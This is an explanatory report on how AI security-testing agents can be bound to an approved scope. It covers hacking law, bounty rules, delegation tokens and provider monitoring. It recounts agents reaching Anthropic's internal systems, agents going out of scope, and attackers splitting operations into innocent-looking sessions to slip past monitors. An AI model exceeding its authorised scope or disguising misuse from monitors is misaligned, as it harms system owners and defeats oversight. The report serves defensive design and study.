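The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information from it. Other parts of the act cover damage and extortion. Some victims can also sue, typically if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, although his reason for using it was improper. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter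 files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

The ruling helps testers somewhat, because a dubious motive alone doesn't make permitted access a crime under this law. By the same reasoning, a good motive doesn't give a tester permission to enter a system that was off limits. The court didn't decide whether contracts and policies can put information off limits or whether only technical barriers can. If a tester's password happens to open a database that the letter excludes, she can't be sure whether entering it is a crime under this law, and she may be in breach of contract either way.

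In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act where the evidence shows that the person did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. It defined this as testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. The department added that calling something research doesn't protect people acting in bad faith, such as those who look for flaws in order to extort the owners. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so a state can still prosecute and a company can still sue. It also doesn't give the researcher permission to access any system.

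Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control it and has no consent from someone who is. It is an offence only if the person knows it is unauthorised. Parliament passed the act without a defence for good-faith research, and security companies have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws within certain safeguards. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced the month before, did not contain one. A minister's statement doesn't protect anyone in court, so a tester in Britain should rely on written consent unless Parliament has changed the act.

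Both laws depend on what a person intended or knew. If an agent accesses Slotwell's server without being told to, prosecutors might struggle to prove that its operator meant to enter it. The case would be easier if the operator had seen the agent do this before and let it carry on.

### Rules for automated testing

Bounty platforms have begun to write rules for AI-assisted research. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) describes the code of conduct of HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies. Researchers who misuse AI get a final warning the first time, a 12-month suspension the second and a permanent ban the third. Misuse includes reporting web addresses that an AI made up, submitting findings without a proof of concept, going out of scope and sending excessive traffic. Where a company's own policy forbids automated tools, running a scanner breaks the code however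 good the finding is, and using an agent to scan the site presumably would too.

Anthropic's bounty terms of May 2026 don't ban agents, but they require researchers to validate every flaw and supply a working proof of concept. Anthropic may reject false or purely theoretical reports from scanners or AI. Researchers must also put their HackerOne name in a header, a line of information sent with each request, so that Anthropic can recognise their traffic. An attacker could copy a researcher's name, so Anthropic would still need to ask HackerOne or the researcher whether the traffic was the researcher's.

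OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* applies the third-party rule to agents' tools. Researchers may look for risks in MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services, but their tests must comply with those services' terms. Anthropic's principles for the flaws it finds cover closed-source software only where it has authorisation for the research.

These rules regulate the researcher who uses the AI, and none treats an agent as able to hold permission of its own. That is sensible, because the owner needs someone who can answer questions and stop the work. But several of the rules were clearly written to prevent poor reports. A ban on made-up web addresses, for example, saves the owner's staff time but does little to stop an agent that finds a real flaw from reading more data than it should.

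### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary and job offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

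Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all of its testing. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) adds that Anthropic accused the startup of breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice for security research.

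The two companies also give different accounts of how long the effort took. Anthropic said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to a business product (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both accounts could be true if Cathedral counted only the hours of the successful attempt.

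It isn't clear which terms applied. Chowdhary writes that the test took place under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, but Anthropic's complaint concerned the bounty. The two sets of research guidelines are nearly identical, so the choice between them hardly affects the rules on data. It could matter a good deal for the third-party software, because the disclosure policy excludes other companies' systems and the bounty's general rules don't. However, a bounty usually lists its targets separately, so the software isn't in scope just because the general rules don't exclude it.

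If a vendor ran the software on its own servers, the disclosure policy didn't cover an attack on them, and Anthropic couldn't have authorised one without the vendor's permission. The exclusion is much harder to apply if Anthropic ran the vendor's product on machines it controlled. Chowdhary notes that the vendors and flaws remain unnamed, so outsiders can't tell who ran the software.

Anthropic's written terms on data are stricter than the standard Cathedral appealed to. They tell researchers to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists. Researchers also may not deliberately access the content of communications, or download or keep any data. Keeping access to a minimum would satisfy the first rule, but deliberately opening a single Slack message could break the second. The list of what the agents "reached" doesn't show whether they opened the messages or only could have.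 Logs of each request would show that, and whether the agents copied anything.

The terms also require written confirmation from Anthropic before a researcher discloses a flaw to a third party or the public. Neither Chowdhary nor Tangermann reports whether Cathedral had that confirmation.

Anthropic reserves the sole right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, so it can decide whether its safe harbour covers Cathedral. That promise applies only to Anthropic's own legal action. A vendor whose servers the agents had entered could still bring its own claim, and a court could disagree with Anthropic about anyone's motives.

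Cathedral may have followed common research standards and still broken this owner's rules, since the owner was free to set stricter ones. Breaking those rules wouldn't mean its research purpose was false. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic, which a thief would have had little reason to do, but as a new security company, it also had an obvious commercial interest in publicising them.

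## Tying an agent's credentials to the approved task

Linden Clinic's letter names two websites, five days and a few forbidden acts, but Harrow's software doesn't enforce these limits, so it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a request to Slotwell's server. Telling the agent about the limits isn't enough, since most of the testers who did so in the study by Yu and colleagues still went out of scope. Harrow therefore has to turn the letter into rules that a program can check before each request is sent, and it needs a reliable way to identify the agent making the request.

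### Why a borrowed password hides the agent

Suppose the clinic gives a Harrow tester a login for its staff portal, and she shares the password with her agent. The portal checks the password and logs her name. The entry is the same whether she, the agent or a thief used the password, so someone reading the log later can't tell which of them opened a file.

The agent can also do everything she can do with that login, including things the test doesn't require. And she can't shut the agent out without changing her own password.

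A long-lived API key has much the same faults. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that anyone who gets hold of such a key can use it, that it usually gives access to the whole service, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post also says that giving agents one's personal and work credentials has quickly become common. An agent that runs under the tester's account on her laptop causes the same confusion even without her password, because the computer treats its commands as hers.

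### A separate identity for the agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the system could use the ID to look up information about it. The researchers thought IDs were most warranted where a system could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

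An ID that is only a name is easy to copy, so the agent also has to prove the name is its own. It can do this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) recommends treating an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs an identity. Companies already use a standard called SPIFFE to identify workloads. When an agent starts, an identity service checks evidence such as which software is running and where. It then issues a short-lived credential that links the agent's name to its key, and keeps issuing new ones as long as the agent passes the checks.

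Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must have no access to these credentials. The model chooses which page to read, and the ordinary software around it attaches the credential. Hidden instructions in a web page might trick the model into requesting the wrong thing, but the model can't leak the credential because it never sees it.

Such an identity shows the clinic that a request came from Harrow's agent 7 and not from the tester herself, but it doesn't show what agent 7 is allowed to do.

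### Passing on limited authority

Many people have used OAuth, the standard that lets one service act for them on another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in and approves the request, and the calendar service receives an access token, a piece of data that specifies what its holder may do, for whom and until when. The calendar service never learns the traveller's password.

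South and colleagues use three tokens to extend this arrangement to agents. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets limits and an expiry date. A service that receives all three can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed. South and colleagues describe a design and report no measurements of how well it works.

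When an agent gives part of its job to another agent, it should exchange its token for one with the same authority or less, so that no agent further down the chain can do more than the user approved. In an example from *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), an accounting agent may read invoices and write entries in the accounts, but the approval lets it delegate only the reading. When it delegates to a second agent, the server issues a five-minute token that allows only reading invoices and works only with the second agent's key. The token still names the user and the first agent, so the record shows the whole chain.

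### The clinic's letter as token fields

McGuinness also proposes a way to link tokens to a task. The agent's software submits a goal, a list of resources, an expiry date and any other limits. An authorisation server works out the specific permissions the task needs and shows them to the person who has to approve them. That person approves these permissions, and the wording of the goal grants nothing by itself. The server then issues short-lived tokens until the approval expires or somebody cancels it.

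Suppose Harrow uses a testing platform that works this way. The platform has already confirmed the clinic's control of both domains and spoken to the IT director. It could encode the letter like this:

| Field | Value | What the platform's software does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved by | Linden Clinic's IT director | Checks for a signed approval |
| Agent | Harrow's agent 7 and its public key | Requires proof that the sender has the private key |
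| Targets | lindenclinic.example and linden-bookings.example | Refuses every other address |
| Dates | 9 a.m. on 8 March to 6 p.m. on 12 March 2027 | Refuses earlier and later requests |
| Appointments | Test appointments 9001 and 9002 | Refuses every other appointment number |
| Actions | Read pages, log in to test accounts | Refuses changes and deletions |
| Speed | Five requests a second | Refuses anything faster |
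| Ask first | Unusual text in the booking form | Holds the request for a human tester |
| Purpose | Authorised security test | Records it |

Several of these values are not in the letter. It forbids opening a real patient's record, but an appointment's number doesn't show whether the patient is real. Harrow and the clinic therefore create two test appointments and allow only those. They also have to agree on how many requests count as flooding the site. The rule on actions is still imperfect, because a badly built site might cancel an appointment when somebody opens a link.

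South and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft such rules from plain English for a person to correct and approve. They concede that the reviewer may miss subtle mistakes, especially in a long set of rules. McGuinness prefers to start from a precise list of requested permissions and cut it down, because the same list and the same policy then always produce the same result. But McGuinness notes that a record of the approval doesn't prove that the approver understood what they were approving or that the server displayed it accurately.

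Agent payments are an easier case. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user gives permission through a signed mandate for the contents of a specific transaction. A purchase has a seller and a price, so the user can approve exactly what will happen. Nobody knows in advance what requests a week of testing will involve, so the clinic has to approve limits instead of individual requests.

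### One request from start to finish

On Tuesday morning, the agent wants to know whether the owner of appointment 9001 can read appointment 9002.

1. The IT director has already logged in to the platform with a passkey, read the fields and approved them. The platform signed the result.
2. The agent's software proves its identity to the platform and receives a token that lasts five minutes.
3. The model asks to open appointment 9002 from the first test account. The software around it attaches the token and signs the request with the agent's private key.
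4. The request reaches a gateway, a program that all of the agent's network traffic has to pass through. The gateway checks both signatures, then the address, the time, the action and the appointment number.
5. Everything matches, so the gateway forwards the request to the booking site. It logs the time, the agent, the approval, the request and its own decision.

In ordinary uses of OAuth, the service that receives the request checks the token. The clinic's booking site isn't set up to check these tokens, and an attack on it may succeed because it checks too little. The limits therefore have to be enforced on the tester's side. The gateway also has to decrypt the agent's web traffic, because otherwise it could read little more than the address.

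The agent makes two other requests on Wednesday, and the gateway treats them differently.

| Request | What the gateway finds | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 10:15 a.m.: open appointment 9002 from the first test account | Every field matches | Allowed |
| Wednesday, 2:40 p.m.: test api.slotwell.example for a known flaw | The token and date are valid, but the address isn't a target | Refused |
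| Wednesday, 2:55 p.m.: send malformed text through the booking form | The address is a target, but the approval requires a person's decision | Held for the tester |

The tester now knows that the form passes its contents to Slotwell, so she rejects the third request. The gateway couldn't have detected that connection from the address. It stopped the request only because Harrow had marked the form for human review before anyone knew where the data went.

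Her decision has to reach the platform through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as a notification on her phone. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a click in the agent's own window isn't sufficient authorisation. The NIST post adds that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending a victim repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one. Harrow would do better to settle routine cases in the fields and ask her only about the few that need judgement.

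Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that ordinary logs tend to record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated the work or how the permission changed. An investigator may later need to know both.

### When the stated purpose is false

The purpose field in the clinic's token reads "authorised security test". A thief could register the same words and sign them with a valid key. The signature would show who made the statement and that nobody had altered it since, but not whether it was true.

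Some designers still want tokens to include an agent's purpose. The IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026) proposes that a token include both the agent's permitted actions and the original intent behind them, which could help a reviewer notice a request that doesn't fit the job. McGuinness also includes an optional purpose field, but forbids the server to use it to create, widen or restrict the agent's authority. McGuinness's proposal also doesn't check whether an action serves the approved purpose. Keeping purpose separate from authority is sensible, because an attacker can write a convincing purpose as easily for a token as for a prompt.

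A limit on network destinations works differently, because the gateway checks the requested address against a list regardless of the agent's reason for the request. It refuses the request to Slotwell whether the agent misread its task, a web page tricked it, or its user lied about the purpose from the start. South and colleagues make the same argument for resource limits in general, since the underlying permissions still restrict what a model can do even if someone tricks it. They recommend using such limits as the foundation and treating plain-language instructions as guidance.

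The list restrains a dishonest user only if someone else confirms that each target's owner has agreed, and if the user can't change the list or send traffic around the gateway. The operators of the GTG-1002 campaign chose their own targets, and if they had also run the gateway, they would have put those targets on the list.

The gateway also can't control where a request goes after its first destination. A permitted site may pass the request on, as the clinic's booking form does. A permitted domain name may start pointing to another company's machine, so the gateway should check the IP address as well as the name.

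### Stolen tokens and broad tools

Anyone who steals an ordinary access token can use it until it expires. A token tied to the agent's key is harder to misuse, because the thief also needs the private key to sign each request. NIST's post recommends this protection, and *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) includes it in a proposed set of rules for agents. Tying the token to a key doesn't help if the intruder controls the machine where the agent runs, because the intruder can have the agent's software sign the requests.

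The other limits still apply to a stolen token. At five requests a second, someone who uses the clinic's token for its full five minutes can send at most 1,500 requests through the gateway, all to the clinic's two sites. A long-lived key, like the one stolen from an Anthropic customer, can stay useful to a thief for weeks.

In McGuinness's design, the server stops issuing tokens as soon as somebody cancels the approval, but tokens already issued can keep working until they expire, unless the receiving service checks them with the server. If the clinic spots a real intruder and wants the test to stop immediately, Harrow has to close the gateway.

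Giving a tool a narrow name offers little protection if the tool can do other things. Harrow might give the agent a tool called "read server logs" that runs any command the agent types. The token would allow only log reading, and every call to the tool would pass the gateway's check, but the agent could still delete the logs. The gateway has to check the command itself, or Harrow has to replace the tool with one that can only read logs.

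Even precise permissions can combine to allow something the principal didn't want. McGuinness's example is an agent that is allowed to read secrets and write documents. The proposal cannot forbid it from writing the secrets into the documents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called Bounded Agents that addresses part of this problem. The system records what an agent does during a session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, but someone still has to identify the dangerous combinations beforehand.

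An agent may also find new credentials during its work. NIST's post warns that even an agent with strict limits may use forgotten credentials to gain more access, and a penetration tester's agent looks for such credentials. If it finds a nurse's password on the booking site and logs in with it, the clinic's log will show the nurse's name, which is the same problem as with the borrowed password. Harrow's gateway log would still show that agent 7 sent the login.

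### Who answers for a subagent

If agent 7 starts five subagents and lets them all use its token, all their work appears in the log as agent 7's. Harrow can avoid this by giving each subagent its own key and a narrower token that records who delegated to whom. Kasselman and colleagues also advise against letting a tool forward the agent's token to another service, which could then use it to act as the agent.

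McGuinness lets the approver set how many times one agent may pass work to the next. A limit of one prevents a long chain, but agent 7 could still hand work directly to a hundred subagents. To prevent that, the approver also has to restrict which agents may receive work or cap the number of tokens.

Withdrawing permission also gets harder when several people share an agent. The same survey describes a system called VERA, which treats each delegation as a separate link. If the clinic and a pharmacy have both authorised Harrow's scanning agent and the clinic later withdraws its permission, the agent keeps working as long as the pharmacy's permission is valid. The system has to record which permission covers each request, or the agent could go on scanning the clinic under the pharmacy's approval.

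These records show how authority passed from one agent to another, but not who is responsible for a bad decision. The director may have approved the wrong list, the tester may have given a poor instruction, or Harrow may have built a tool that did too much. In Enterprise Security Tech, Surace comments on new guidance about agents and calls for every agent to have a human owner, with someone signing off on what it may do and which systems it may touch. For the clinic's test, the letter and the token should name the agent's owner at Harrow before the work begins.

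### Signed requests to strangers

The gateway protects people who have never heard of the test, but it gives them no way to verify the agent's stated purpose. If a request from Harrow's agent did reach Slotwell, its staff would see traffic from an unknown program, possibly labeled as security research. They couldn't rely on that label, because any program can be made to send it.

In *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose that automated programs sign their web requests. The program's operator publishes its public keys at a standard place on its website, and each request includes their location. The receiving site fetches the key and checks the signature. Anthropic asks bounty researchers to put their HackerOne names in a request header. Signatures would improve on this because an attacker can copy a name but can't sign with somebody else's key.

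Some websites can already check these signatures through Cloudflare, which filters their traffic. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explanatory article on the method, Cloudflare recommends that each signature expire after about a minute. But Cloudflare doesn't check the one-time numbers that would reveal a repeated request, so someone who captured a signed request might be able to resend it during that minute.

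A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a public card on which the operator describes its bot's identity, purpose and expected request rate. The operator fills in the card, so the stated purpose is still only a claim. The account hackerbot-claw, which called itself a security research agent while it attacked software projects, could have published such a card and signed every request. Its targets would then have known that the requests came from the same operator and could have blocked that key, but they would have had no more reason to believe the research claim. A known operator does have something to lose, unless it can easily start again with a new website and key.

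### Traceability and privacy

A record that links every action to one approval also reveals a good deal about the people involved. McGuinness puts the same task identifier on every token so that an auditor can follow the task across services. But any two services that receive the tokens can compare their identifiers and learn that they are handling the same task. The tokens may also reveal business limits, such as the most an agent may spend.

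The clinic's token for a security test shows that the clinic is being tested, on which days and with what restrictions. This would help an attacker, since staff may be ignoring strange traffic that week. Harrow's gateway should therefore remove the token before it forwards a request.

South and colleagues also raise the concern that the company handling the logins can see which services a person's agent uses and build a profile of that person. They discuss digital credentials that let the holder reveal only the facts a service needs, and different pseudonyms for different services. McGuinness leaves such pseudonyms to future work because they make tasks harder to trace.

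Harrow can make its agent's requests traceable without making the trail public. It can keep the full record itself and give outsiders a random reference number that means nothing without that record. If Slotwell complains about a request, it can quote the number, and Harrow can look up the agent and the approval. This works only if Harrow answers honestly, so the platform or the clinic should also hold a copy of the record. Whoever holds the records has to protect them, since they may describe unfixed flaws. Kasselman and colleagues advise logging a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself, because a thief could use any working tokens found in the log.

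### Where the standards stand

Most of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lasts up to six months unless its authors renew it, and publication doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it.

| Work | Main contribution | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | IDs for individual instances of AI systems | Research proposal from 2024 |
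| South and colleagues | Linked tokens for user, agent and delegation | Research proposal from 2025, with no measurements |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Workload identity and OAuth for agents | Adopted by an IETF working group, which continues it under a new name |
| McGuinness | Tokens linked to an approved task | Individual draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Kumar | Key-bound, narrowing tokens for agents | Individual draft, expires 3 March 2027 |
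| Meunier and Major | Signed requests from bots | Working-group draft, expires 5 March 2027 |

The proposals overlap a good deal. Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, had already proposed a way for agents to act on a user's behalf, but their draft expired in February 2026. Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, tries to combine several extensions in one system. IETF minutes published in June show its OAuth group sorting through rival proposals for agent identity, some of which share an acronym. At a meeting of the workload identity group that month, Yaron Sheffer supported the work by Kasselman and colleagues but complained that it felt like a "shopping list of standards", according to the IETF's notes. Sheffer wanted it to explain how workload identity and OAuth fit together, particularly for authorisation.

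The group has since adopted that draft, but Kasselman and colleagues don't specify how to translate a plain-language task into permissions, which is the step that matters most for Linden Clinic. McGuinness fills some of this gap, though each authorisation server still translates tasks according to its own policy, and a separate system has to check individual actions.

In the United States, NIST is planning a demonstration project that would use commercially available technology and produce a practical guide. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the responses and now accepts comments on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

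Booth and colleagues limit this first effort to agents inside organisations, where the owner can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. That would cover a company testing its own network. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so Slotwell couldn't use the guide to decide how to handle a stranger's agent that has a valid signature and claims to be there to help.

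## Comparing what an agent does with what it was said to be for

People who falsely claim to be running a security test can word every request convincingly, but they still need the agent to do things that an honest tester wouldn't need. A thief has to move a clinic's data elsewhere, and a spy wants a way to get back in next month. These actions become visible over hours or days, so a model's provider, or a testing firm that watches its own agents, can compare them with the stated purpose.

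### Six signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | Usual in a real test | Suggests a pretext | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | One client's systems | Dozens of unrelated organisations | A testing firm with many clients |
| Scope | A signed letter or a published policy | A target list that only the operator wrote | The letter exists, but nobody gave it to the agent |
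| Found credentials | The tester reports them and uses them only as the rules allow | The agent stores them and tries them elsewhere | The client asked a red team to see how far a password would get it |
| Bulk data removal | A few test records as proof | The agent copies whole databases to outside storage | A backup, or dummy data for testing the client's alarms |
| Lasting access | None, or access that the tester lists and removes | Hidden accounts or programs that stay behind | A red-team exercise that lasts several weeks |
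| Report | It reaches the owner | It stays with the operator | The test isn't finished, or somebody else delivers the report |

What each sign means depends on the agent's stated purpose. A backdoor into the clinic's server is consistent with a month-long red-team exercise, but not with checking whether one booking page exposes appointments.

Good documentation is weak evidence of honesty. Anthropic reported that Claude's thorough records of the GTG-1002 attack would help its operators plan the next stage. The extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies had agents retest their findings and merge them into a running report, as a careful tester would. Attackers and testers differ in who gets the report. A provider can watch an agent write one but usually can't see where it goes, so it would have to ask the owner.

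Attackers' plans to return are harder to pass off as security work. According to Anthropic, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials in victims' systems to keep access after the victims replaced the stolen ones. A red team might do the same with permission, but it would give the client a list of everything to remove.

The strongest signs often come late. One of those affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. A provider that waited to see whether the owner received a report would discover the attack long after the damage, so it has to act on earlier, weaker signs, such as a set of targets that doesn't fit the claim.

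### Joining records from separate sessions

GTG-1002 split its attack into ordinary-looking tasks, and a provider that judges each request separately will miss an operation like that. An invented example shows what it would see:

| Session | What the agent did | How it looks alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, account A | Listed the software on a web server | An administrator's inventory |
| Tuesday, account B | Wrote a program to log in to a staff portal with a saved password | Routine automation |
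| Thursday, account A | Compressed a database and copied it to outside storage | A backup |

Together, the records might show that all three systems belong to one clinic, that the password came from a file on the web server, and that the clinic doesn't own the storage. An analyst still wouldn't know whether the clinic had agreed to a test, but would have a good reason to ask.

A provider can join records only if they share something, such as the customer's organisation, an API key, a target's address, or a password that appears in two sessions. The provider also has to keep the records long enough for someone to compare them. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so analysing each exchange and discarding it at once isn't enough. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data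 Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same case and adds that some people disguise threats as routine research.

Some attackers keep files that connect their separate sessions. In the GTG-10007 espionage operation, a lead agent divided the work among many subagents. The operators saved target lists, harvested credentials and standing instructions in files so that each new session could resume the campaign. A single session that loads such a file may reveal more about the operation's purpose than hundreds of separate commands.

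Joining records can also mislead. If two Harrow testers work for two clients through one company account, their combined records can look like one agent attacking two unrelated organisations. If a thief uses Harrow's API key, the thief's activity appears in Harrow's records. The analyst then has to separate the records, perhaps by noticing that one stream of activity differs sharply from what the firm usually does. Separating them also protects the owner of a stolen key, who may not know about the theft.

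### From an automatic flag to a decision

Providers describe their monitoring only in outline, but the steps generally run in this order:

1. A classifier, which is software trained to sort requests into categories, checks each request as it arrives and blocks activity that the provider forbids outright.
2. Other automated systems look for patterns across related requests and flag those that suggest misuse.
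3. A person reads the flagged records, compares them with the stated purpose and considers innocent explanations.
4. If the records don't settle the matter, the reviewer asks the customer for the scope or for a contact at the target.
5. Investigators look for connected accounts. The provider may then restrict or ban them, warn victims and inform the authorities.

In urgent cases, the reviewer has to act before finishing every step. If an agent is copying patient records to an unknown server, a temporary block makes sense while the reviewer calls the clinic.

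A human reviewer can recognise a client's name or a plausible contract where a classifier detects only an attack technique, but may also see the client's secrets. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved staff can review retained conversations from its most capable models, for example after an automated system flags them. The company records each access in a log that reviewers can't change.

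### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also studied which behaviour distinguishes the users it considers most dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from the larger set of accounts banned in that period because there was enough detail about what the users did.

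For each account, the researchers wrote a summary of the activity, picked out the techniques the summary described and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

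The score adds these parts instead of multiplying them, so that a zero in one doesn't cancel the others. For example, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce an exploit that can spread by itself. The beginner has no bad intent, but the provider still needs to know. A high score therefore indicates concern, but doesn't establish that anyone lied about their purpose.

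Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks, and 560 of them used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted risk as well. The highest-risk users were three to five times as likely as the sample overall to use techniques such as extracting passwords from an operating system, packaging collected data, and planting hidden programs to control a web server.

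Other features that investigators often rely on were weak indicators of risk. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had one of 0.27, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Whether people used the chat interface, the API or Claude Code didn't matter either. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out and connect many stages of an attack.

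The result for lateral movement may be partly circular. Using a model inside a victim's network probably raises the scores for the model's contribution and for impact, so users who do this would score higher almost by definition. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before measuring its correlation with the rest, but they describe no such adjustment for lateral movement.

They also found that the share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They conclude that more attackers are using AI, which may be true, but a selected subset of bans can't show it.

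A sample of banned accounts can't show how to tell an attacker from an honest tester, because it has no comparison group of honest testers. Red teams also extract passwords and move between machines (lateral movement), because clients hire them to. Lateral movement appeared in 6.5% of the banned accounts. If it appeared in 30% of honest red teams' accounts, it would count in a user's favour. The sample also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never caught, and it would count any tester banned by mistake as malicious.

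The study is more useful for deciding which suspected attackers to investigate first. Anthropic is already using it to expand its classifiers, and the expanded classifiers could flag more honest testers too. The company could measure this by checking how often they flag members of its verification programme.

### Adding up the evidence

One sign rarely shows whether an agent is part of an attack, but several together can change the odds a great deal. In the invented population used earlier, 5,000 of the 1,000,000 people who ask for security help are attackers, which gives odds of 1 to 199. Suppose agents use found passwords on further machines 20 times as often in attacks as in honest work, and leave themselves a way back in 10 times as often.

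| Evidence so far | Attackers | Honest users | Odds | Chance of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| Uses found passwords (40% of attackers, 2% of honest users) | 2,000 | 19,900 | About 1 to 10 | 9.1% |
| Also leaves a way back in (50% of those attackers, 5% of those honest users) | 1,000 | 995 | About even | 50.1% |

After both signs, the odds that a user is an attacker are 1/199 × 20 × 10 = 200/199, or about even. After the first sign alone, about ten out of eleven users who show it are honest, even though the sign is 20 times as common in attacks. Because so few users are attackers, a small error rate among honest users produces most of the flags.

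Multiplying the ratios works only if each one still holds among people who show the earlier sign. A client who hires a red team to imitate an intruder may ask it both to use found passwords and to leave a way back in. Among honest users who use found passwords, the share who leave a way back in might then be 25% instead of 5%. That would leave 1,000 attackers and 4,975 honest users. Leaving a way back in would be only twice as common among attackers, and the odds that a user who shows both signs is an attacker would be about 1 to 5.

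Providers can make a cruder version of this mistake by counting one event twice. If one detector flags a large download and another flags the same file leaving the network, both alerts come from one piece of evidence.

If a user is about as likely to be an attacker as an honest tester, that is enough reason to ask for evidence. Asking 1,995 such users for a scope letter and a contact at the target would delay the 995 honest ones, but it could expose the 1,000 attackers. Publicly accusing all of them would mean making 995 false accusations, and an honest tester could lose clients she might not win back even with an apology.

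Users' answers are evidence too. If a provider asks 1,000 attackers and about 1,000 honest users to have the target's owner confirm the test, and 5% of the attackers and 90% of the honest users can do so, then 950 attackers and about 100 honest users will fail. Roughly nine in ten of those who fail are attackers, which is a good reason to suspend their access. Naming them publicly would still be reckless, because it would wrongly accuse about 100 people. The request also warns attackers, so a provider may want to preserve the records and pause the riskiest work before sending it.

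These rates are invented. A provider would have to measure how often each sign appears among attackers and among honest testers, but the study of banned accounts has data only on attackers.

### Keeping records without exposing clients

The records of Harrow's work for the clinic describe unfixed flaws and may contain patient data, and Harrow's contract may forbid it to share either. A copy kept by the model's provider could also be stolen, and more people might be able to read it. But without a copy, the provider can't join the records later.

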